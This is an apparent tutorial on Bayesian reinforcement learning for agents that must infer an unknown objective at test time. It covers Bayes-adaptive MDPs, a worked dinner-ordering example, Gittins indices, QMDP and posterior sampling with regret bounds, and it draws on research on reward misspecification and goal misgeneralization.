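# Inferring unknown objectives at test time with Bayesian reinforcement learning

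## The problem and the tools it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, learns from numerical rewards which actions to prefer. Bayesian reinforcement learning adds a probability distribution over whatever the agent does not know about its task, and updates that distribution by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The unknown is usually how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions, but it can also be the objective, meaning what people want the agent to achieve. The agent then has to infer its objective at test time, the period after training when it meets a new task or person and must adapt.

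Designers can prepare an agent's skills in advance, but not its objective when that depends on a task or a person the agent has yet to meet. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a user build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the user's plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), simulated robots had already learned a broad repertoire of behaviour, but could learn about the new task only from the rewards they received at each step. A language model serving a new user is in much the same position if it has only a few of that user's choices between replies to go on.

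### Why one fixed reward is not enough

The obvious alternative, training the agent on a single reward function and deploying it, can fail even when the designer is careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward that works well on both. After deployment the robot meets lava. Its terrain detector returns nonsense, so the reward for crossing is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment Alice considered, because none contained lava, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of which of the two she meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat a written reward as an observation about the intended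 one, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training reward is right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) imagine a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn the same reward in most mazes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is not in the corner, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far a policy's average return may fall below the best possible when training ends, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within this tolerance goes to the corner after deployment and misses the cheese. This is because a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 1 in a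 fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within $\varepsilon$. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, but standard training did produce this failure in their grid-world experiments.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best one, so that the two goals require different behavior. This works well if the designers have a reward they can trust in those mazes, but it helps less when the correct reward differs from one user to the next. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the simplest case: user A prefers a formal reply to a casual one, and user B prefers the reverse. A single reward model fitted to both scores the replies about equally and satisfies neither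 user. More data from the same mix of people would only give a more precise estimate of their average preference. There is usually too little data to train a separate model for each person. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, one of their three benchmark datasets, average only 5.7 conversations each.

Standard training can also fail to produce an agent that works out the objective for itself. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO had no trouble building a house when the plan was visible. With the plan hidden, the assistant with a recurrent memory contributed about 0% of the finished house, and the simulated user needed roughly as many actions as when building alone (203 against 200). They argue that most of the assistant's early guesses are wrong and lower its reward, so PPO settles on a policy of building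 almost nothing. The reward was correct throughout, but PPO could not learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time from such a noisy signal.

The harm from a wrong objective depends on the agent's abilities. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that maximises a fixed proxy for its designer's true reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. They focus on settings where most conceivable outcomes are worth close to nothing to the designer. They prove that under these conditions a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward, while random or simple behaviour stays safe.

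If a Bayesian agent holds a distribution over reward functions but expects no further evidence, and maximises expected reward, it ranks its options by the average of those functions, which is itself a fixed reward function. The distribution therefore changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent can still learn something or plans cautiously where the hypotheses disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used cautious planning, and their robot avoided the lava.

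### Decision processes with a hidden objective

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the following parts:

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, together with a distribution over starting states;
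- a reward function $R(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and a horizon $T$, at which the episode ends.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is its discounted sum of rewards, and an optimal policy maximises the expected return

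$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over everything chance might do.

We represent an uncertain objective as a reward function $R_\theta(s, a)$ whose parameters $\theta$ the agent does not know. These parameters can be a single number, a list of weights on features such as "reaches the goal" and "dirties the rug", or the whole plan of a house.

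The transition probabilities can be unknown as well, and historically they got most of the attention. The running example in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) is an online shop that knows it wants to maximise profit but has to learn how customers respond to its suggestions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that the emphasis arose because dynamics are often hard to model in advance, whereas designers set the reward from their knowledge of the domain. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the same type, in which the driver of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness brakes a few times to find out how the road behaves, which adds some time to the lap.

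The extension to unknown rewards is easy in principle. The agent keeps a distribution over $\theta$ alongside, or instead of, one over the transitions, and the main new difficulty is choosing a sensible prior. In practice, evidence about the objective is harder to get. The agent observes a next state at every step, which tells it about the transitions, but it learns about $\theta$ only if a reward signal or a person supplies evidence. Errors about the objective also have different effects. An agent driving a car skids if it is wrong about the road, but if it is wrong about the objective, it may drive skillfully to the wrong place. From here on, unless the text says otherwise, the objective is unknown and the agent knows how the world responds or has learned it beforehand.

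Acting under an unknown objective is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent does not see the full state. It receives an observation, whose probability depends on the hidden state and the last action, and must choose its next action based on everything it has observed so far. It can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, without losing any information relevant to its decisions.

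Beck and colleagues put the identity of the task into the hidden state. When only the objective is unknown, the hidden state is the pair $(\theta, s)$: the agent sees $s$, never sees $\theta$, and $\theta$ stays put while $s$ changes. Their observation includes the latest reward, which POMDPs in other fields usually leave out. It has to, because for an agent without human guidance the reward is the only thing that carries information about $\theta$. (A planner can then treat the belief as part of the state.)

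### Bayes' rule for the objective

Before any evidence, the agent has a prior $p(\theta)$, which assigns a probability to each candidate objective. It also needs a likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$, the probability of observing the evidence $D$ if $\theta$ were the true objective. Once $D$ is in, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

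The numerator is larger for objectives that were plausible beforehand and that made the evidence probable. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. With a finite list of candidates, the integral becomes a sum. The posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next, and "belief" here means the current distribution. The rule applies to any kind of unknown. For example, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) applies it to the parameters of the transition function.

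In a few cases the update takes only simple addition. Let $\theta$ be the probability that some action gives a reward of 1 rather than 0, and let its prior be the Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1, which treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. The update adds the number of successes to the first parameter and the number of failures to the second. After three successes in four tries, the posterior is therefore the Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 2, whose mean is two thirds. Realistic reward functions have no such simple update. The denominator sums over every possible reward function, and when the evidence is human behaviour, the likelihood often contains another hard sum, over everything the person could have done, so most practical methods approximate the posterior.

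The formula has two weaknesses. If the prior gives the true objective zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it. And if the likelihood poorly describes how the evidence was generated, the agent can become confident in the wrong $\theta$.

### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is a reward the agent receives. The likelihood is then the probability of that reward, in that state, under each candidate $\theta$. Rupf and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state plus some noise, where $\theta$ lists the weights. Finding the weights becomes a regression problem, and their agents identified an unfamiliar reward function within a few episodes. However, a person or system has to score the states the agent visits. Rupf and colleagues point out that this is difficult and resource-intensive when the agent works from camera images and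 the scorer must judge success from a single image.

A demonstration records what a person did in given states. The person knows the objective, at least implicitly, and the agent estimates how probable these actions would be if the person's objective were $\theta$. This requires a model of how people choose, typically one in which better actions are more likely but people sometimes make mistakes. A comparison records which of two options a person preferred, and learning from it requires a similar model.

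*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. A person making a comparison sees both options, while the set for a demonstration is implicit and includes everything the person might have done instead. An implicit set can be enormous, which makes the choice more informative, but the agent has to guess what was in it, and a bad guess distorts the inference. In one of the paper's examples, a robot navigates around a rug. A person who prefers a path around the rug to a path across it reveals something about rugs but nothing about the destination, because both paths end in the same place. A demonstration of the same route is also evidence about the destination, since many of the paths the person could have taken end somewhere else.

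All this evidence can update the same belief. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, write the likelihood of a mixed collection as a product,

$$p(D \mid \theta) = \prod_m p(D^{(m)} \mid \theta),$$

with one factor for each type of feedback $m$. The product is valid if the types are independent of one another once $\theta$ is fixed, which would fail if, say, the person's tastes changed between the demonstration and the comparison. The attraction of combining them is that they have different gaps. Demonstrations constrain the reward only along the routes the person took, and comparisons leave open the trade-offs that the two options did not involve. Baur and colleagues also include ratings and emergency stops, and Alice's written reward would fit the same scheme. Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons are the three that matter most in what follows.

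### A small example

An assistant orders dinner for a user. It can order a spicy dish, which is worth 1 if the user likes spice and 0 if not, or a plain dish, which is always worth 0.65. The unknown $\theta$ has two values, "likes spice" and "does not". The prior probability that the user likes spice is 0.6, perhaps because six in ten earlier users did. The assistant could learn more by ordering the spicy dish and receiving the reward, by watching what the user orders unaided, or by asking which of two dishes the user prefers.

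A single reward model fitted to all users would assign a value of 0.6 to the spicy dish and 0.65 to the plain one. An agent using this model would always order plain food for everyone, even though most users prefer the spicy dish. For a single order with only the prior to go on, plain is still the correct choice, because the spicy dish has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, which is less than 0.65.

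## Planning when the objective is uncertain

Plain food is the right choice if the assistant orders only once. If it will order again next week, ordering a spicy dish tonight is also useful because the user's reaction shows the assistant what to order from then on. An agent that compares only tonight's expected rewards ignores the value of that information. To account for it, the agent has to plan over what it will know later as well as what will happen. The standard way to do this is to include its belief about the objective in the state.

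### Joining the belief to the state

Two agents in the same state $s$ may have good reason to act differently if one has seen more evidence about $\theta$. The planner therefore works with the pair $(s, b)$, called a hyper-state, where $b$ is the current belief. An MDP whose states are hyper-states is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) defines one for an agent that is unsure about both transitions and rewards, deriving each of its parts from a part of the original MDP.

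The agent does not know which $\theta$ is true, so it predicts the next state by averaging over its belief:

$$P^+(s' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, P_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

If only the objective is unknown, the transitions are the same under every $\theta$, and the average is just $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The reward gets the same treatment:

$$R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_\theta(s, a).$$

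This is the calculation that gave the spicy dish an expected value of 0.6.

Next comes the belief. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief,

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, p(r \mid s, a, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, p(r \mid s, a, \theta')}.$$

Before acting, the agent does not know which reward $r$ it will receive, so its next belief is uncertain. Once it observes $r$, the belief update is deterministic. The denominator is also useful for planning because it is the probability $p(r \mid s, b, a)$ that the agent should assign in advance to each reward, and so to each belief it might hold next.

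The form of $p(r \mid s, a, \theta)$ depends on the kind of reward. For rewards that take a few discrete values, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues suggest a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. They suggest a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread for real-valued rewards, but warn that a uniform prior on the spread can drive the posterior towards a spread of zero. The agent would then treat a noisy reward as an exact measurement.

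The next hyper-state depends only on the current one and the action, so the new model is an ordinary MDP, though a much larger one, and the usual theory applies. In particular, it has a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With $n$ steps left,

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \left[ R^+(s, b, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_r P(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, b, a)\, V_{n-1}(s', b') \right],$$

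where $V_0 = 0$ and $b'$ is the belief that follows from $a$ and $r$. A policy that takes the maximising action in every hyper-state is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return under the prior.

In this equation, information has value only through $V_{n-1}$, to the extent that a better belief leads to better choices in the remaining steps. There is no separate bonus for exploration. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal policy generally earns less reward than the best policy for a known $\theta$, because it may have to use some actions to learn about $\theta$.

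Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the unknown objective is the position of a goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the cells where the goal could still be and rules out each one it finds empty. From the second 15-step episode onwards, it does as well as an agent given the position from the start. The agent plans across several episodes. If it planned only for the current episode, it would gain nothing from information useful only in the next one, which is why the number of dinners matters so much below.

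### From Bellman to the modern version

Zintgraf and colleagues trace the Bayesian treatment back to a 1956 paper by Richard Bellman. Bellman and Kalaba gave it a general form in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, revised in 1959. They considered a controller that knows neither the outcome of its decisions nor the probabilities of the outcomes. Its state combines the physical state of the system with an "information pattern", the current distribution over what is unknown, and their recurrence is defined over both. In listing what a decision-maker might not know, they wrote that "we may not even know the over-all purpose of the process".

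Bellman and Kalaba's worked example, however, is about unknown dynamics. A controller tries to keep a quantity near zero while random shocks, each either 0 or 1, push it upwards. The probability of a 1 is unknown. After $m$ ones and $n$ zeros, the belief about that probability depends only on the prior and the two counts, so the information pattern shrinks from a function to two integers. They needed this reduction because their general recurrence works with functions of functions, which they considered effectively impossible to compute.

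Early work also considered unknown rewards. Silver (1963) took a Bayesian approach to both transition probabilities and rewards in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Zintgraf and colleagues cite Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) as a source of the framework. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit the Bayes-adaptive MDP, as they define it, to Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002). In their basic version, the belief consists of counts of observed transitions, and an extension adds the unknown reward parameters to the hyper-state.

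### Two dinners

We can now solve the dish example for two orders. We assume that the assistant receives the user's enjoyment as its reward and that both dinners count equally ($\gamma = 1$). Every dinner starts from the same situation, so the only part of the hyper-state that changes is $b$, the probability that the user likes spice.

We start from the end. With one order left, information has no further use, and

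$$V_1(b) = \max(b,\ 0.65).$$

With two orders left, a plain dish is worth 0.65 now and leaves the belief alone. A spicy dish is worth $b$ now and reveals the user's taste. With probability $b$ the user likes it, and the assistant orders spicy again for a reward of 1. Otherwise it switches to plain for 0.65. Starting with spice is therefore worth

$$b + b \times 1 + (1 - b) \times 0.65.$$

At the prior of 0.6, this comes to $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 1.46$, compared with 1.30 for two plain dishes. The assistant gives up 0.05 on the first dinner and gains 0.21 on the second. The third possibility, plain first and spicy second, is worth only 1.25 because the assistant gets the information too late to use it.

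Ordering a spicy dish first is better than ordering two plain ones when $0.65 + 1.35b > 1.30$, which means $b$ must exceed about 0.48. With only one order, the threshold was 0.65. A second dinner therefore makes it worth trying spice on a user who is slightly more likely to dislike it than to like it.

The same reasoning works for any number of orders $n$. Spice first is worth $nb + (n-1)(1-b) \times 0.65$, and trying it pays if

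$$b > \frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.35n}.$$

| Orders left | Trying spice pays if the prior exceeds | Spice first (prior 0.6) | Always plain | Taste known in advance (prior 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.32 | 1.95 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 4.04 | 3.25 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 6.50 | 8.60 |

With ten orders to come, the assistant should try spice even if the user has only a one-in-six chance of liking it. If the user has a 0.4 chance of disliking spice, trying it first has an expected total value 0.26 lower than knowing the user's taste in advance. This gap is the same for any number of orders, because the only possible loss is one dinner worth 0 instead of 0.65. The assistant should experiment at the start, if at all. If spice is not worth trying with ten orders left, it will not be worth trying with nine, because the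 assistant's belief will be the same and it will have fewer orders in which to use the answer.

One shortcut is to update the belief after every dinner but plan each time as if the current average were the truth. Control theorists call this heuristic certainty equivalence. An agent using it compares 0.6 with 0.65, orders plain, learns nothing and faces the same comparison the next night. Its belief is correct throughout, but its plan assigns no value to improving that belief. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* repeats an objection from the 1960s that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, the heuristic may never supply the information needed to recognise it.

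### When the reward stays hidden

So far the assistant has seen whether the user enjoyed the meal. Suppose now that it places the order and receives no reward signal or other feedback. The user's enjoyment still determines how well it has done.

*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) splits the belief update into two steps. The agent first updates on the next state, then uses the resulting belief to predict the reward, and updates again when the reward arrives. If the agent already knows the dynamics, only the reward update can change its belief about $\theta$, so without a reward the belief stays at the prior however long the agent acts.

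In the dish example, $b$ remains 0.6. Two spicy orders are worth 1.20, one of each is worth 1.25 and two plain orders are worth 1.30, so experimenting with a spicy order only lowers the total. The best policy over $n$ orders is to order plain every time, for a total of $0.65n$, while an assistant that knew the user's taste would average $0.86n$. The total shortfall therefore grows by 0.21 per dinner and reaches 21 after a hundred dinners, compared with 0.26 for the assistant that can see the user's enjoyment.

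Many cases lie between these two. Suppose that after a spicy dinner the assistant gets a rating that matches the user's real taste with probability $q$. With two orders, trying spice and then following the rating is worth $0.99 + 0.47q$, which exceeds 1.30 only if $q$ is above about 0.66. A rating with $q$ between 0.5, which is a coin flip, and about 0.66 is therefore informative but too unreliable to justify trying spice.

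A deployed assistant usually can't see its rewards, because most users do not score every action, so its evidence has to come from what they do or say. Suppose the assistant watches the user order once before placing any orders itself, and that the user always picks the dish they like better. The assistant's belief then jumps to 0 or 1, and the average value of every later order rises from 0.65 to 0.86, a gain of 0.21 per order for as long as it keeps ordering. If the assistant could see the user's enjoyment anyway, the same demonstration would only spare it the risk of one bad dinner, a gain of 0.26 in total over two or more orders.

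The Bellman equation needs little change to handle such evidence. Under each $\theta$, the probability of what the person did or said replaces the probability of a reward. If the assistant can ask for evidence, asking is another action with its own penalty. Suppose a question reveals the user's taste but annoys them by 0.3. The answer is worth 0.21 before a single order and 0.42 before two, so the assistant should ask only when two orders remain. Specifying the likelihood remains difficult, since a real user sometimes orders plain food only because the spicy dish is sold out.

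### Why exact solutions are rare

The dish example has one uncertain number and an experiment that settles it at once. Duff and Barto describe a slightly harder problem, in which an agent divides twenty flips between two coins with unknown biases and tries to get as many heads as possible. Each flip has four possibilities (two coins, two results), so there are $4^{20}$ possible histories, about a trillion. But the belief depends only on how many heads and tails each coin has produced, not on the order of the flips. These four counts can take at most 10,626 combinations in twenty flips, few enough for any computer to work backwards through the hyper-states.

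The saving is enough only for small problems with short horizons. In an MDP with just two states and two actions, where either action can lead to either state, Duff and Barto need eight numbers to describe the belief about the transitions, plus the state itself. The number of hyper-states to examine grows exponentially with the horizon, which they call, after Bellman, "the problem of the expanding grid". Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that if every state can follow every other, $|S|^t$ hyper-states are reachable after $t$ steps, which is $10^{20}$ for ten states and twenty steps.

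Bandit problems are the great exception. In a bandit problem the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, and trying one action changes nothing about the others. John Gittins proved in 1979 that the agent can then compute a single number for each action separately, the Gittins index, and always take the action with the largest. For an action with belief $b$, the index is

$$G(b) = \max_{\tau} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

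the best achievable ratio of discounted reward to discounted time, where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop taking the action. For the spicy dish the best rule is to stop after the first dinner the user dislikes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no final dinner, the expected discounted reward is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and the expected discounted time is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4$. The index is therefore about 0.94, far above the plain dish's 0.65, and the assistant should try spice. With $\gamma = 0$ the index falls back to 0.6.

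Most unknown objectives violate the theorem's conditions. One $\theta$ usually affects many actions, so a user's reaction to a curry is also evidence about the chilli and the ramen. Actions also usually change the state, for example when an assistant in a half-built house places a block where the user wanted a door.

Zintgraf and colleagues list other obstacles besides planning. The designer often does not know how to parameterize the possible reward functions. Even with a suitable $\theta$, the posterior may be impossible to compute, for instance when there are as many hypotheses as the Minecraft house plans. If the posterior is correct, planning over future beliefs is still typically intractable. Practical systems therefore approximate the planning, learn the update from earlier tasks, or do both. The exact solution remains useful as the standard for judging them, at least on problems small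 enough to solve.

### Ordinary generalisation as hidden uncertainty

The agents discussed so far were designed to account for their uncertainty. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that any agent trained on a limited set of tasks faces similar uncertainty, even if its designer never meant to hide anything from it.

"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo the handwriting is different, and if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should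 have peeked. The task is fully observable in the usual sense, because the map contains everything the robot needs. But the robot doesn't know how to read the new map, and this affects its decisions in the same way as if the otters' location were hidden.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with what they call an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, as opposed to chance in the world. Let $M$ be the true MDP, including its rewards, and $D$ what the agent saw in training. Bayes' rule gives a posterior $p(M \mid D)$ over the MDPs that could still be the real one. At the start of each test episode, nature draws an $M$ from this posterior and keeps it fixed. The agent sees the state but not $M$. They prove that if the true MDP really does come from the assumed prior, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test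 time:

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right].$$

The best policy for new tasks is therefore the Bayes-optimal one. It generally has to adapt during the episode, because what happens early on is evidence about $M$.

Their first experiment turns image classification into a sequential game. An agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the game continues with the same picture until the agent guesses correctly. The authors trained an agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns a fixed best guess for each picture. On unfamiliar pictures, it either got the label right immediately or repeated the same mistake at every step. Agents with the same training performance did better on new pictures if they guessed at random after a first error, or if they tried labels in order from most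 to least probable.

The Bayes-optimal policy here is to guess the labels in order of probability, eliminating each one that proves wrong. Suppose an agent gives "boot" a probability of 0.7 and "sneaker" 0.3. Under this policy it makes 0.3 wrong guesses on average. If it always guesses "boot", it never finishes three games out of ten. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses can still avoid getting stuck by randomising. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. This gives about 0.92 wrong guesses on average, which is better than never finishing but worse than the 0.3 achieved with memory. General-purpose randomisation is not a reliable fix, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

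They also prove that a Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are not the best in any of the MDPs the agent considers possible. The zookeeper's peeking is an example. A robot that was sure of any one hypothesis about how to read maps would walk straight to the otters, so peeking is worthwhile only because the robot does not know which hypothesis is true. Similarly, an assistant that was certain of the user's taste would never ask the dinner question.

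To test the idea on harder tasks, Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalises each policy for departing from a combination of all four. They tested it on Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. When they cut the Maze training set to 50 levels, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. These results are modest evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since they cover only four games, chosen because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance in them. LEEP's policies have no memory, so the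 results support hedging between hypotheses but don't show how much an agent would gain by working out which one is true.

The argument also applies to objectives, but the agent can learn which objective is correct only if its observations depend on it. If every training maze had the cheese in the corner, a Bayesian version of the earlier mouse would keep both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" in its posterior. If it observes a reward on reaching the right place, its best plan in a new maze is to try one place, and then the other if no reward arrives. But in the epistemic POMDP the agent observes only the state, not the reward. This is enough in the clothing game, because the game visibly continues after a wrong guess. If the maze looks the same whichever goal is correct, the mouse never finds out, and the best it can do is maximise the average of the two rewards, perhaps by visiting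 both places if it has time.

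## Cheaper substitutes for optimal planning

Practical methods skip some of the work of planning over every belief the agent might come to hold. We can see what they lose in the dish example, where the best possible total over two orders is 1.46. As in the optimal solution, the assistant sees whether the user enjoyed the meal.

### Planning as if the answer will arrive anyway

The QMDP rule, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. For each candidate $\theta$, the agent solves the ordinary MDP in which $\theta$ is known. This gives $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The agent then averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

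$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a).$$

This takes little computation if there are few candidates, because the agent solves each MDP once and then only has to recompute an average.

With two dinners to go, QMDP scores the plain dish at $0.65 + 0.86 = 1.51$ and the spicy dish at $0.60 + 0.86 = 1.46$, so it orders plain. The next night, with the same belief and one order left, it orders plain again, for a total of 1.30. The score for spicy is correct, because a spicy dinner reveals the user's taste. The score for plain is too high, because it includes 0.86 for the second dinner, which the assistant could achieve only if it had learned something from the first. A longer horizon doesn't help, because every extra dinner adds 0.86 to both scores. A certainty-equivalent agent also orders plain every night, but for the opposite reason, since it plans as if there were nothing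 left to learn.

A QMDP score is never below the true value of an action, since knowing $\theta$ cannot make optimal play worse. The score is exact when the objective will be revealed after the next step whatever the agent does. If the user will order for themselves tomorrow while the assistant watches, serving a plain dish tonight loses no information, and QMDP correctly chooses it. The rule fails when the agent must give up immediate reward to learn. It would never ask the dinner question that carries a 0.3 penalty for annoying the user. With two orders left, it scores asking at 1.42 and the plain dish at 1.51.

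Similar problems can be hard to spot in larger systems. In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) study "model-free" Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about the values of actions instead of about transitions and rewards. They prove that all earlier methods of this type solve an approximation to the Bayesian problem, and that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal one. Their own network avoids this in the limit of complete optimisation.

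### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one $\theta$ from its posterior at the start of each episode and solves the ordinary MDP for that $\theta$. It follows the resulting policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior on everything it observed. The method is often called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed the idea in 1933. Malcolm Strens applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000 as a heuristic.

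Let each dinner be an episode. With probability 0.6 the assistant draws "likes spice" and orders the spicy dish, after which it knows the user's taste and earns 1.46 over the two dinners on average. Otherwise it orders plain, learns nothing and draws again. Its second dinner is then worth $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.62$, for a total of 1.27. Overall it earns

$$0.6 \times 1.46 + 0.4 \times 1.27 = 1.384,$$

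which is better than QMDP's 1.30 and somewhat short of the optimum. The gap stays small over a longer run. On average the assistant orders two thirds of a plain dinner before it first tries spice, so its total shortfall against an assistant that knew the user's taste levels off at 0.40. The Bayes-optimal shortfall is 0.26, while QMDP's grows by 0.21 every night.

This shortfall is the agent's regret. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave one of the first regret guarantees for a method that does not rely on optimistic estimates. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $\tau$ steps and $T$ steps in all, they prove that the expected regret is

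$$O\left(\tau S \sqrt{A T \log(SAT)}\right).$$

The bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. The bound holds for any prior, as long as the expectation is over true MDPs drawn from that prior.

The proof uses the fact that, given the evidence so far, the true MDP and the sampled one have the same distribution, so their best achievable returns are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the return the agent expects under its sample minus the return it gets, on average. On the first dinner, an assistant that has drawn "likes spice" expects 1 and gets 0.6 on average, while one that has drawn the other hypothesis expects 0.65 and gets it. The expected regret is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. An agent keeps losing reward only if its samples keep being wrong about the states it visits, and visiting those states supplies the data that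 corrects them.

Goo and Hong (2026) tightened the result in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, where the rewards and transitions may differ from step to step, they prove that the leading term is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Earlier proofs with sharp rates required a prior under which different parts of the MDP are independent. Goo and Hong allow any correlations, which matters here because a single $\theta$ usually determines the rewards in many states.

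These bounds are of little use for the first few episodes, which are the ones that matter when an agent has just met a new user. Goo and Hong's bound has a second term of order $S^2AH^2$, which is 200,000 before constants and logarithms for 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. The agent can lose at most 20 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 10,000 episodes. An agent that already knows the transitions and only has to learn $\theta$ should do far better, but the theorem doesn't quantify the improvement. It also assumes exact sampling and exact planning.

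In simulation, posterior sampling has done well against methods with similar guarantees. Osband and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim, a chain of six states where an agent can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current to a large one. Over 10,000 steps, the regret of posterior sampling was about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm that uses optimistic estimates for whatever it has not explored.

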